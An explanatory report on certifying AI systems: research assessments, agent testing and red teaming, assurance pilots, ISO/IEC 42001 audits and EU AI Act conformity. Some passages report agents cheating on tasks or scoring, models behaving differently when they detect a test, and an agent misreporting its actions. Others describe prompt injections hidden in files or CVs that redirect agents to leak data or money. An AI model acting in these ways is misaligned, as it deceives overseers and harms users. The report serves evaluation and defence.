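In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed the AI system in RIOT, improved it and assessed it again. RIOT is an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression, recorded by a webcam. A network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The original software was no longer maintained, so the researchers rebuilt the network to have a baseline they could modify.

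Autischer and colleagues used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It is a detailed questionnaire that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor collects evidence for each criterion and uses it to argue that the system meets that criterion. The team examined reliability and fairness, which they had rated as medium risk, but left out other medium-risk dimensions for lack of time.

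The baseline was right on 53.9% of its validation images. Further tests showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, compared with the 25% that an even spread over four emotions would give. Its entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is about 1.39. The network often ranked the right emotion first, but only by a very small margin. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the network was not dependable and that the accuracy figures in its documentation had obscured this.

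They then enlarged the network from about 1,700 parameters to over 300,000 and added a third collection of photographs. They also trained the network on images altered to simulate poor lighting, blur and head coverings. They used a program called FairFace to help label the faces by gender, race and age, which the original data did not record.

The new network scored 68.2% on test images, above the 60% minimum. Its confidence rose to 78.7% and its entropy fell to 0.53. Accuracy was 69.8% for women and 66.2% for men, and it was nearly 70% for white faces, 67% for Asian faces and 62% for African-American faces. Autischer and colleagues judged these gaps acceptable and concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions.

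Accuracy was below 60% in two cases, at 54.9% on blurred images and 45.6% for people aged 70 or over. The team accepted the first result because the installation can control blur. They accepted the second because they could not find more training photographs and older people were not the main audience, but they wrote that other uses would require a fix before certification.

The rise in confidence is also weaker evidence than it looks. If both averages cover the same images, the new network's confidence is about ten percentage points higher than its accuracy, while the old network's confidence was far too low.

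The study could not establish how well the system works on visitors in front of the RIOT webcam, because the test images came from existing photo collections. It had no independent assessor, examined only two of the six dimensions, and does not count as a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act.

### The CertAInty scheme

An earlier Swiss project, CertAInty, tested whether a system's confidence matched its accuracy. Zurich University of Applied Sciences developed the scheme with CertX, a certification company. According to *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, the team analysed 38 standards, laws and guidance documents and turned them into objectives. Each objective has "means of compliance", which can be processes, documents or technical tests. The reliability part eventually had 36 objectives and 105 means of compliance. It distinguishes between ordinary inputs,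 difficult inputs within the intended use, and inputs outside that use. The team also evaluated 95 technical methods, because existing standards rarely specified which to use.

In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (2024), Denzel, Brunner and colleagues applied part of the scheme to a network that classifies skin lesions. They used a public collection of 25,331 images in nine diagnostic categories. For each level of noise or brightness, they ran 1,000 simulations on every test image. They measured accuracy, expected calibration error and the Brier score. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score is based on the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. Zero is the best value for both.

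| Disturbance | Mean accuracy and published 95% interval | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, weaker | 72.6% ± 7 points | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Brightness, stronger | 71.1% ± 15 points | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Noise, weaker | 71.3% ± 13 points | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Noise, stronger | 69.7% ± 21 points | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Both, weaker | 69.1% ± 29 points | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Both, stronger | 67.5% ± 35 points | 0.21 | 0.57 |

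Accuracy fell by only five points between the first row and the last, but calibration error more than doubled. A doctor who used the network's confidence to decide which images to re-examine would get much worse guidance in poor conditions, and accuracy alone would barely show this.

The intervals describe variation between simulated disturbances, so they don't measure how well the network would do on new patients. The last interval extends to 102.5%, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Denzel and colleagues also made maps of the pixels that influenced a diagnosis, which could help a doctor check the diagnosis. They did not report what share of melanomas the network missed, which is probably the figure a hospital would want first.

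Billeter, Brunner and colleagues (2024), in *A Certification Scheme for Artificial Intelligence based Systems*, tested a network that finds seven kinds of vehicle in photographs of construction sites. They trained it until its average precision on the validation images exceeded 90%, a goal they called arbitrary. On the test images, the average over the seven classes was about 87%. This is a small example of why a laboratory needs data that played no part in training decisions.

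Precision was also a questionable goal for a system that might have to warn workers about vehicles, because missing a vehicle is worse than raising a false alarm. The network found 97% of bulldozers but only 62% of dump trucks and 59% of mobile cranes. The crane figure is very uncertain because the test set held only 5% of the data, or about 23 cranes, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 75%.

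Billeter and colleagues then simulated 13 disturbances, including snow, fog, dust and motion blur. They reported that these significantly affected performance, especially in combination, but gave no figures. They left adversarial attacks for later. They planned to set target ranges from the results, whereas the Part 3 draft requires setting limits before the test.

Both examples used public images. Denzel and colleagues explained that the industrial partners whose products they had tested wanted to stay anonymous. The two papers therefore show how an assessor could apply the scheme, but not whether the scheme can distinguish a reliable commercial product from an unreliable one.

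## Testing generative models and agents

Suppose the camera company adds a chatbot that answers factory workers' questions. A worker asks whether acetone is safe for cleaning the plastic lens cover. "No, it clouds the plastic" would be a good answer, and so would two paragraphs that end by recommending soapy water. A third answer might be right about acetone but recommend another solvent that does the same damage. The laboratory can't grade these answers just by counting matches with an answer key, as it did for scratched handles.

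The chatbot may also answer differently the next time, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Workers can type anything, including questions about other machines. If the company turns the chatbot into an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks, the agent might order lamps or slow the conveyor. The tester has to check the agent's actions as well as its text, since an agent could stop the line and then write that it had refused to.

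### Repeated runs

Because a model's answers vary, testers run the same task several times. A factory cares about how likely an agent is to succeed every time. If the runs are independent, an agent that orders the right lamp 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of getting ten orders right in a row. For dangerous abilities, the chance of at least one success matters more, because an attacker can try again. An agent that breaks into a computer in 20% of its attempts has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

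*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes measured this variation. In the cybersecurity part, two open-source models each made ten attempts at each of 79 hacking puzzles. One model solved 45 of the puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did the same on 39. With a single run, the result on about half the puzzles would therefore have depended partly on luck. The uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

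A model's settings can also affect its test results. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, lowered one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's. A test report should therefore list the settings.

### Questions and graders

A program can grade some answers, such as a number, a multiple-choice letter or computer code that either runs or fails. For free text, the tester writes a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain and avoid. A person or another language model then uses the rubric to grade the answer.

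Rubrics are hard to write well. AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a tool that summarises medical reports. A rubric might weight every fact equally, although a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps may be useless. Some measures of "faithfulness" require the source documents to support an answer, while others only require that the answer not contradict them. If a chatbot answering from a camera manual recommends vinegar, which the manual never mentions, it would fail the stricter measure and pass the other.

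Model graders are fast and cheap, but they can make serious errors even when they agree with people on most answers. Suppose that human experts judge 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers acceptable and 100 unacceptable. A model grader passes 98% of the acceptable answers and 30% of the unacceptable ones. It agrees with the experts on 952 answers, or about 95%, and its overall pass rate of 91.2% is close to the true 90%, even though it missed 30 of the 100 unacceptable answers.

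If experts grade a sample themselves, the tester can correct the average:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate − b) / (a − b)

where a is the share of acceptable answers that the grader passes and b is the share of unacceptable answers that it passes. Here that gives (0.912 − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30) = 0.90. The correction does not show which answers the grader got wrong. Estimating b also requires plenty of bad answers, which a good chatbot rarely produces, so testers may have to write some.

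Published error rates for graders vary a lot between tasks. Selectstar, a South Korean company that tests AI, released a judging model called Davi in October 2026. *셀렉트스타, 디시전 AI '다비(DAVI)' 공개* (최, 2026) reports that Davi was right on 89.2% of 231 questions in one test, six questions more than a competitor (86.6%). On a test of grading feedback in Korean, it was right only 72.5% of the time. Selectstar planned to add Davi to its testing product in November.

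### Agents tested in nine languages

The other part of the joint exercise, led by Singapore, dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The European Commission and institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom also took part in the exercise. They assembled 156 tasks in English, mostly from public test sets, and translated them into eight languages, including Korean, Hindi and Kiswahili.

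In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. The remaining tasks contained a risk that the user had overlooked, such as a password in one of several tweets that the agent was asked to post from a file. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved.

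The agents ran on two models, a larger closed one that passed an average of about 46% of the tasks (33% to 57% across languages) and a smaller open one that averaged about 23% (14% to 35%). These figures reflect more than safety, because refusals of harmless requests and some technical errors also counted as failures. In English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, so a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. The larger model did better in every language, but the smaller differences between languages may be due to chance or poor translation.

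Human annotators graded every run, and two other models did so separately. One model grader disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One model grader treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another case, a grader noted that the agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded the run as an outright refusal. Although stricter than the humans in Mandarin, the model graders were usually more lenient, which would favour the applicant in a certification scheme.

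The humans also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name. A better grader would not resolve these disagreements, so the scheme owner has to decide such cases.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The security company Gray Swan ran a month-long public contest with the UK AI Security Institute in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours (Gray Swan, 2025). About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. Ordinary users wouldn't see failures at this rate, because the attackers chose inputs to cause failures and could reuse attacks that worked.

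A later contest focused on instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, its 464 participants launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and none of the models withstood them all. A scheme that certified only unbreakable systems would probably certify none of these models. It could instead require a system to withstand a set amount of effort. For example, a chatbot might pass if two experienced attackers with full access to it could not extract customer data in 40 hours. The test report would have to state the attackers' time, skill and access, because an insecure product can look secure when the attackers are weak.

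### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

A language model is only one part of a chatbot. The company also writes standing instructions for it, connects it to documents and tools, and may add filters. Yifan Jia, who runs the Singapore testing company AIDX, says that a safe model does not guarantee a safe service (정, 2026, *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'*). The camera chatbot could run on an excellent model and still give bad advice if someone loaded last year's manual.

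IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the pilot in February 2025 to learn how to test whole applications. They matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these 33 participants were based in Singapore. Nine of the applications were in full use, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve were for staff and five for the public. The applications included an airport chatbot, a bank's email generator for wealth managers, and a tool for screening job candidates.

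Participants were most concerned about inaccurate or inconsistent answers, then about unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use. Standard question sets rarely fitted these risks, and testers used them for only five applications. More often, they wrote questions for the specific application or simulated unusual situations. They also used red teaming for seven applications. Most testing combined model graders with human review.

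Changi General Hospital's application reads medical reports and recommends when each patient should return for a check. The obvious test compares its recommendation with a doctor's. The tester, SoftServe, also checked the facts the model extracted against the correct ones, then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to find the recommendation that should follow. These extra tests can show whether a wrong recommendation came from misreading the report or misapplying the guideline. They also reduce reliance on model graders, because ordinary programs can do the comparisons.

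Finding or creating suitable test data was difficult in 13 of the 17 cases. Five testers had trouble with slow or limited access to the application, and five with confidentiality or security rules. In four cases they could not see enough of the application's intermediate steps, and in three they struggled to get repeatable results.

Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. A contributor from the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote in the pilot report that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. That number is far too low, since the formula for failure-free tests gives about 92,000. At that failure rate, 10,000 prompts have only about a 63% chance of producing even one failure.

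IMDA and AI Verify Foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot offers good evidence about how testers work but none about how many of the 17 applications were reliable. Participants asked for common test standards and for accreditation of testing firms. IMDA has since published guidance for companies, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which covers five risks and discusses what scores are good enough. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in an OECD policy catalogue, describes a programme that has continued to match deployers with testers since July 2025.

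### Models and services in South Korea

South Korea's AI Safety Institute mainly tests models, while Selectstar tests the services that companies build on them. The institute has its own testing platform in Seongnam, near Seoul. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026) reported in October that the institute examines recent Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action by agents. A bank could use such results to rule out a risky model, but they would not show whether the bank's chatbot explains loans correctly.

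Outsiders have had little chance to check the institute's work. According to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (이, 2026), the institute kept its results private from its launch in November 2024 until June 2026, when it decided to start publishing them gradually. It had only six technical evaluators in September 2026, according to *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국* (김, 2026).

Selectstar writes tests for each customer's service and adds red teaming. *“대출 된다”는 AI 오답 잡는다* (정, 2026) describes staff reviewing the results of a financial advice chatbot. One error they look for, given in the headline, is telling a customer that a loan is available when it is not. Such an answer can be fluent and polite, so a general test for offensive content would miss it.

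Automation makes these checks much faster. In *셀렉트스타는 어떻게 은행 '신뢰성 검증' 도맡았나* (이, 2026), Selectstar's chief executive says the company evaluated an internal question-answering system for NH Nonghyup Bank in 50 minutes, and estimates that the job would take 60 days by hand. The time saved is useful only if the automated grades are accurate.

Selectstar also tested a talking Baby Shark character before an exhibition in Seoul. 김 (2026), in *“엉뚱한 질문에도 아기상어답게”*, reported that the test used 2,500 scenarios and found a block rate of about 99% for unsuitable content.

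### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), Gray Swan reported its own tests of AI agents in 25 scenarios. The tracker includes the share of runs in which each model cheated on its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
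| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Such rates depend on how the tester defines and detects cheating. In its research, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. For example, an agent told to improve the door-handle camera would be cheating if it edited the test photographs to raise its score when the rules forbade editing them. The institute uses a language model to search the records of each run for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the search can miss cases.

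The tracker can help a buyer compare models. The developer's name is a poor guide, since one of the two Google models cheated almost eight times as often as the other. But the rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios. A company whose agents do different work, with fewer permissions and a person approving each purchase, could see much more or much less cheating.

A ranking also lacks most of the elements of a certificate. It sets no requirement that a model must meet, so a buyer cannot use it to judge whether 4.1% is acceptable. It does not cover a finished product for a stated use, and no certification body has reviewed the evidence or agreed to recheck the product. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* shows that the company also sells safety tests to AI developers. This does not show that the ranking is biased, but a certification scheme would need rules to manage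 the conflict of interest.

Selectstar launched its own public ranking of AI models in November 2026. It includes the models' answers as well as their scores, according to 김 (2026) in *셀렉트스타, AI 모델 성능·안전성 비교하는 리더보드 공개*. Buyers can therefore check some of the grading themselves.

### Objections and replies

Critics point out that test results go out of date quickly. Developers release new models every few months, and a supplier can update the model behind a chatbot without the chatbot's owner changing anything. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models. Testers can reply that automated tests, unlike a full reassessment, are cheap enough to repeat after every update. Repeating them works only if the supplier announces updates or lets customers stay on a fixed version.

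Another objection is that graders make mistakes, and the joint exercise supports this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that some agents in its own tests had cheated, either by obtaining information that gave away the solution or by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. CAISI found these cases by using a language model to search the test records, which suggests that testers can catch at least some of the errors and correct the scores. A grader with known, stable errors may be good enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot, but one that disagrees with people on 15% of answers is too inaccurate to enforce a 1% failure limit unless experts check many of its decisions.

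Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so testers try to make simulated tools realistic. They should also compare test results with records from live use.

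## Certifying the company's management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for the organisation that makes or uses an AI system, whereas a product test examines one version of one system. Organisations of any size can apply for certification, including those that only use AI products bought from others. The standard has the same structure as ISO 9001 and other management standards, so a company that already follows one of those can build on its existing procedures.

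### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

India has adopted the standard word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Senior managers must issue an AI policy, provide the staff and money to carry it out, and decide who reports to them on how well the system is working.

The company must then set criteria for acceptable risk and assess its AI systems against them. The maker of the door-handle camera might identify the risk that a customer's new polish will hide scratches. It would estimate how likely this is and how much it could harm the company, individuals and society. If the risk is too high, the company chooses a treatment, such as asking customers to send in sample photographs every month. A designated manager approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

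A separate impact assessment covers the consequences for people and society, including those from foreseeable misuse. For example, a factory might use the camera's defect counts to decide which polishers to dismiss, although the maker didn't design the camera for that. The company must consider the impact assessment's results in its risk assessment.

Internal auditors check at planned intervals that the company follows the standard and its own rules, and senior managers review the results. A company that finds a fault must correct it, look for the cause, check for similar faults elsewhere and confirm that the remedy worked.

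An annex lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk. They cover policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for users, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. Most of them require the company to define or document something. The control on testing, for example, requires it to "define and document verification and validation measures" and specify criteria for using them, but does not set a limit on errors, such as how many scratches a camera may miss.

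### Choosing the scope and the controls

The company decides which parts of its business the management system covers. The camera maker could include its inspection cameras and leave out the agent that orders lamps. But ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management systems, requires certifiers to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the camera's software runs on another firm's servers, the risk assessment has to cover that connection too.

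The company also compares its planned controls with the annex and records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. The company can leave out a control that its risk assessment shows to be unnecessary, unless a law or another outside requirement demands it. A factory that only uses the camera could reasonably exclude the controls on developing AI. The camera's maker would find it much harder to exclude monitoring after sale if its risk assessment lists changes of polish as a danger.

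Two certified companies can therefore use quite different controls. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the European standard written for the EU AI Act cannot let providers choose controls in this way. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the standards meant to support the Act, although the European committee CEN adopted it unchanged in March 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023).

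### From application to renewal

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation body, sets out the rules certifiers follow, combining the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 with the additions in ISO/IEC 42006.

The company first states the scope of certification it wants, its sites, the work it outsources and any consultants it has used. It must also say whether it will withhold confidential material such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the company gives them access.

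In **Stage 1**, the auditors mainly review documents. They read the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability to learn how the management system is supposed to work and whether the company is ready for the next stage. The certifier reviews their written report before deciding whether to proceed.

In **Stage 2**, auditors check whether the company follows its own documentation. They interview staff, watch them work and examine records, usually on site, though the rules allow remote auditing where the risks are acceptable. At the camera company, they might pick one software release and ask for its test results, the name of the person who approved it and the complaints that followed. They could miss a bad release because they see only a sample, and they have to state this limit in their report.

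A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. The auditors describe the evidence for it but may not suggest a cause or a solution. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity and accept its plan for correcting any minor one. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision.

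Auditors return at least once a calendar year, and the first visit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. These surveillance audits can be narrower than the original one, but they always cover internal audits, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. In the third year, auditors examine the whole system again in a recertification audit. The certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, and must suspend a certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements.

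Between visits, the company must report changes that could affect its management system, such as a new owner, the departure of key technical staff or a major change in its processes. It would not normally have to report a routine update from version 3.2 of the camera to version 3.3. This makes the certificate much easier to maintain than a product certificate, but the company may be selling a version that no one outside it has examined.

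### Who may audit, and who checks the auditors

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, about a year and a half after the standard that companies have to meet. Under its rules, as NABCB reproduces them, each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI;
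- 24 hours of training that covers AI management audits;
- experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years.

One year of AI-related work is not much preparation for judging whether a company has tested a neural network properly, but the rules partly compensate by requiring the team as a whole to understand machine learning, the client's industry and the client's type of AI, such as image recognition. Team leaders need further experience, but during a transition period that runs to the end of 2027 at the latest, they can count information security audits in place of AI audits. Certifiers may not outsource the audit or advise their own clients on AI management.

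Accreditation bodies check that certifiers meet these requirements. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) ran a pilot in which its assessors watched certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. In September 2025, UKAS named seven certifiers that were close to finishing and said that another 12 were applying. BSI (2025), the British standards body, which also sells certification, announced on 17 November that it was the first to gain accreditation. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported the accreditation of another of the seven in March, and LRQA has also announced that it is accredited.

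The pilot has ended, and UKAS's ordinary operations staff now manage the assessments, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. BSI also holds accreditation from the Dutch body RvA and, since March 2026, from the American body ANAB (BSI, 2026). In August, UKAS also accredited PECB to certify individuals who set up or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026).

This is quick progress for a standard published three years ago, but no certifier has yet taken a client through a full three-year cycle under UKAS accreditation.

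### Reading a certificate

The rules specify what a certificate must contain. The entries below are invented for the camera company.

| Line | Entry | What a buyer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Client and location | The camera company, head office and one development site | Work at the company's other sites is outside the certificate |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The edition the auditors used |
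| Scope | Design, development and support of AI inspection cameras | The activities covered, but no software version or miss rate |
| Statement of applicability | Version 4 | Which list of controls applied at the audit; the buyer has to ask for the list itself |
| Dates | Effective 1 June 2026, expires 31 May 2029 | The period of certification, provided that the certifier does not suspend it |
| Certifier and certificate number | Name, address, mark and a unique code | Whom to ask whether the certificate is still valid |
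| Notice | This certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services | The camera itself is not certified |

The scope and the statement of applicability deserve the most attention. If the scope said "AI-assisted customer support", the certificate would be genuine but would not apply to the camera. The company might not publish its statement of applicability, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to make the necessary controls available to outsiders only "as appropriate".

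ISO/IEC 42006 adds the notice about labelling. Under the general rules, the camera company may not put the certification mark on the camera or its box. It may state on the box that it has a certified AI management system, if the statement names the standard and the certifier and does not imply that the camera is certified.

Company web pages can be harder to interpret than certificates. Genesys, which supplies cloud software for call centres, lists its certification on a page titled *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* and gives the territorial relevance as "Global". This describes where the standard is relevant, not which Genesys products or offices the auditors examined. To find that out, a customer needs the scope line, which the certifier must normally provide on request.

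### Can a well-run process produce a bad camera?

The main objection to management certificates is that a company can follow careful procedures and still sell a camera that misses one scratch in five. That camera passes if the maker's own target is to catch 75% of scratches. The auditors could question whether the target suits the customers' needs, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum detection rate for them to enforce.

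The objection is weaker if the company sets itself a demanding target. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the company has met its management system's objectives. If one objective is to miss fewer than 1% of scratches and the records show that the company misses 20%, the auditors have clear grounds for a finding. A buyer could therefore learn more from the company's objectives and latest results than from the certificate.

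Defenders of management certification reply that good processes catch faults that no single test can. If a factory changes its polish in June, a laboratory test of the camera in January cannot show the effect. A company that monitors its cameras and investigates complaints may notice the rise in missed scratches, trace it to the polish and warn its other customers. It could also check its records of where training photographs came from and find that some had ended up in the test set.

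This is a good argument for having such processes, but it is an argument for certification only if certified companies use them and get better results. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have a long record, so the most useful evidence comes from older management standards.

### Evidence from workplace safety and quality

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard required procedures but set no maximum number of failures. The researchers combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual American workplaces.

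Certified workplaces were safer, partly because the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. To separate this prior difference from the effect of certification, the researchers used propensity score matching. This method estimates how likely each workplace is to seek certification, given its recorded characteristics, and pairs certified workplaces with uncertified ones that were about as likely to seek it. They then compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups (difference-in-differences).

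An invented example shows why the second step matters. Certified factories average 10 injuries a year before certification and 6 afterwards, while the average at the matched factories falls from 10 to 7.5 over the same period. Injuries at the certified factories fall by 40%, but they would probably have fallen to about 7.5 without certification. The estimated effect of certification is the drop from 7.5 to 6, or 20%.

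Viswanathan and colleagues found an effect of the same size for all injuries and illnesses, and a 24% reduction in cases where the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties.

Matching can only account for differences recorded in the data. If a factory hires a manager who cares about safety, and she both applies for certification and replaces the dangerous machines, the effect of her work may be wrongly attributed to the certificate. The certification data also came from an association of certifiers, according to Bureau Veritas, which itself sells certification, but the injury data came from a government survey. The study is fairly strong evidence that certification of a process can be associated with better outcomes.

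The evidence on ISO 9001 is less direct. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with matched non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings than surviving non-adopters. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

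None of these outcomes counts defective products, which is what a buyer of a quality-certified product would most want to know. Selection is also a serious problem, because a company that expects to grow has more reason to pay for certification than one that expects to close, and its managers may know things about its prospects that the data do not show. Levine and Toffel also used propensity scores, which cannot correct for such private knowledge.

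Selection effects matter less to a buyer than to a government. If careful companies are more likely to seek certification, the certificate helps a buyer find them even if the audit improves nothing. A government that made certification compulsory would bring in the careless companies too, and the certificate would be useful only if the process improved the companies.

Even a real improvement could leave a product unreliable. If certification reduced missed scratches by 20%, a camera that missed 20 in every 100 would still miss 16.

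The effect may also be smaller for AI, because the company is less likely to learn of failures. Worker injuries happen on the certified site, and managers usually hear about them, but a camera fails in a customer's factory, where a missed scratch may go unnoticed until somebody buys the door. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on monitoring and on reports from outsiders that are meant to close this gap, so an auditor's most useful question for the camera company may be how it finds out about the scratches its cameras miss.

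## The European Union's route from risk class to CE marking

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and attach the CE marking. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, largely because the standards that explain how to meet them were late. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the other changes.

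### Is the system high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. AI that is a safety component in one of these products is high-risk if the product law requires an outside assessment. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and biometrics.

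Suppose a company sells a program that reads job applications, scores them and shows the employer the 20 highest. Annex III covers AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates, so the program is high-risk. An exemption for minor tasks might apply to a program that only converted CVs into a common layout. The scoring program cannot use this exemption because it profiles people by using their personal data to predict how well they would do the job. A provider that relies on the exemption must still record its reasons and register the system, though the 2026 regulation shortened the registration form.

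The camera that inspects door handles is not high-risk. Annex III does not list its use, and under the 2026 regulation a system used solely for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component.

### What the screening program has to achieve

Article 8 requires the provider to meet all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, taking into account the system's purpose and the state of the art.

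| Article | Requirement | Example for the screening program |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Notice that career breaks lower scores, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | Check whether the past hiring decisions in the training data favoured men |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Describe the design, data, tests and known limits |
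| 12 | Record events automatically | Log each score and the software version that produced it |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions | Tell employers how accurate the program is and for which applicants it does worse |
| 14 | Allow human oversight | Let a recruiter overrule or ignore a score |
| 15 | Reach appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Resist CVs with hidden text that tells the program to award 100 points |

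The words "acceptable" and "appropriate" are imprecise. If the program shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women, Article 10 requires the company to look for the cause and act on it, but no article sets a maximum permitted gap.

Some gaps are also hard to measure because applicants seldom state their ethnicity and EU data protection law restricts its collection. A new Article 4a lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers may not share the data with others and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

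Article 17 also requires the company itself to have a quality management system, with written procedures covering, among other things, design, testing, data, product changes and complaints from authorities.

### From the technical file to the CE marking

The company compiles technical documentation covering everything listed in Annex IV of the Act. This includes the program's purpose, how the company built it, the test results, the risk assessment and the plan for monitoring it after sale. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to draw up.

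The company then carries out the Annex VI assessment, called internal control. It checks that its quality management system satisfies Article 17 and that the file shows compliance with the product requirements. It also checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. Nobody outside the company takes part, so this is a first-party check.

If the result is positive, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the program's compliance. It adds the CE marking, which software can display on screen, and registers itself and the program in an EU database, much of which will be public. An applicant who knows the program's name could look up its stated purpose but would not find a certificate, because no certifier has examined the program.

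After the sale, the company collects information on how the program performs for its customers. If the company learns that the program marks down women for maternity leave, it has to correct, disable or withdraw the program. Such discrimination could also count as a "serious incident", which the company must normally report to a national authority within 15 days of learning about it. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, only three months before companies must have one.

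National authorities can demand the file, test the program and order the company to take it off the market. Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But someone has to notice the fault first, and a rejected applicant rarely knows what score the program gave or how other applicants fared.

### When a notified body has to do the assessment

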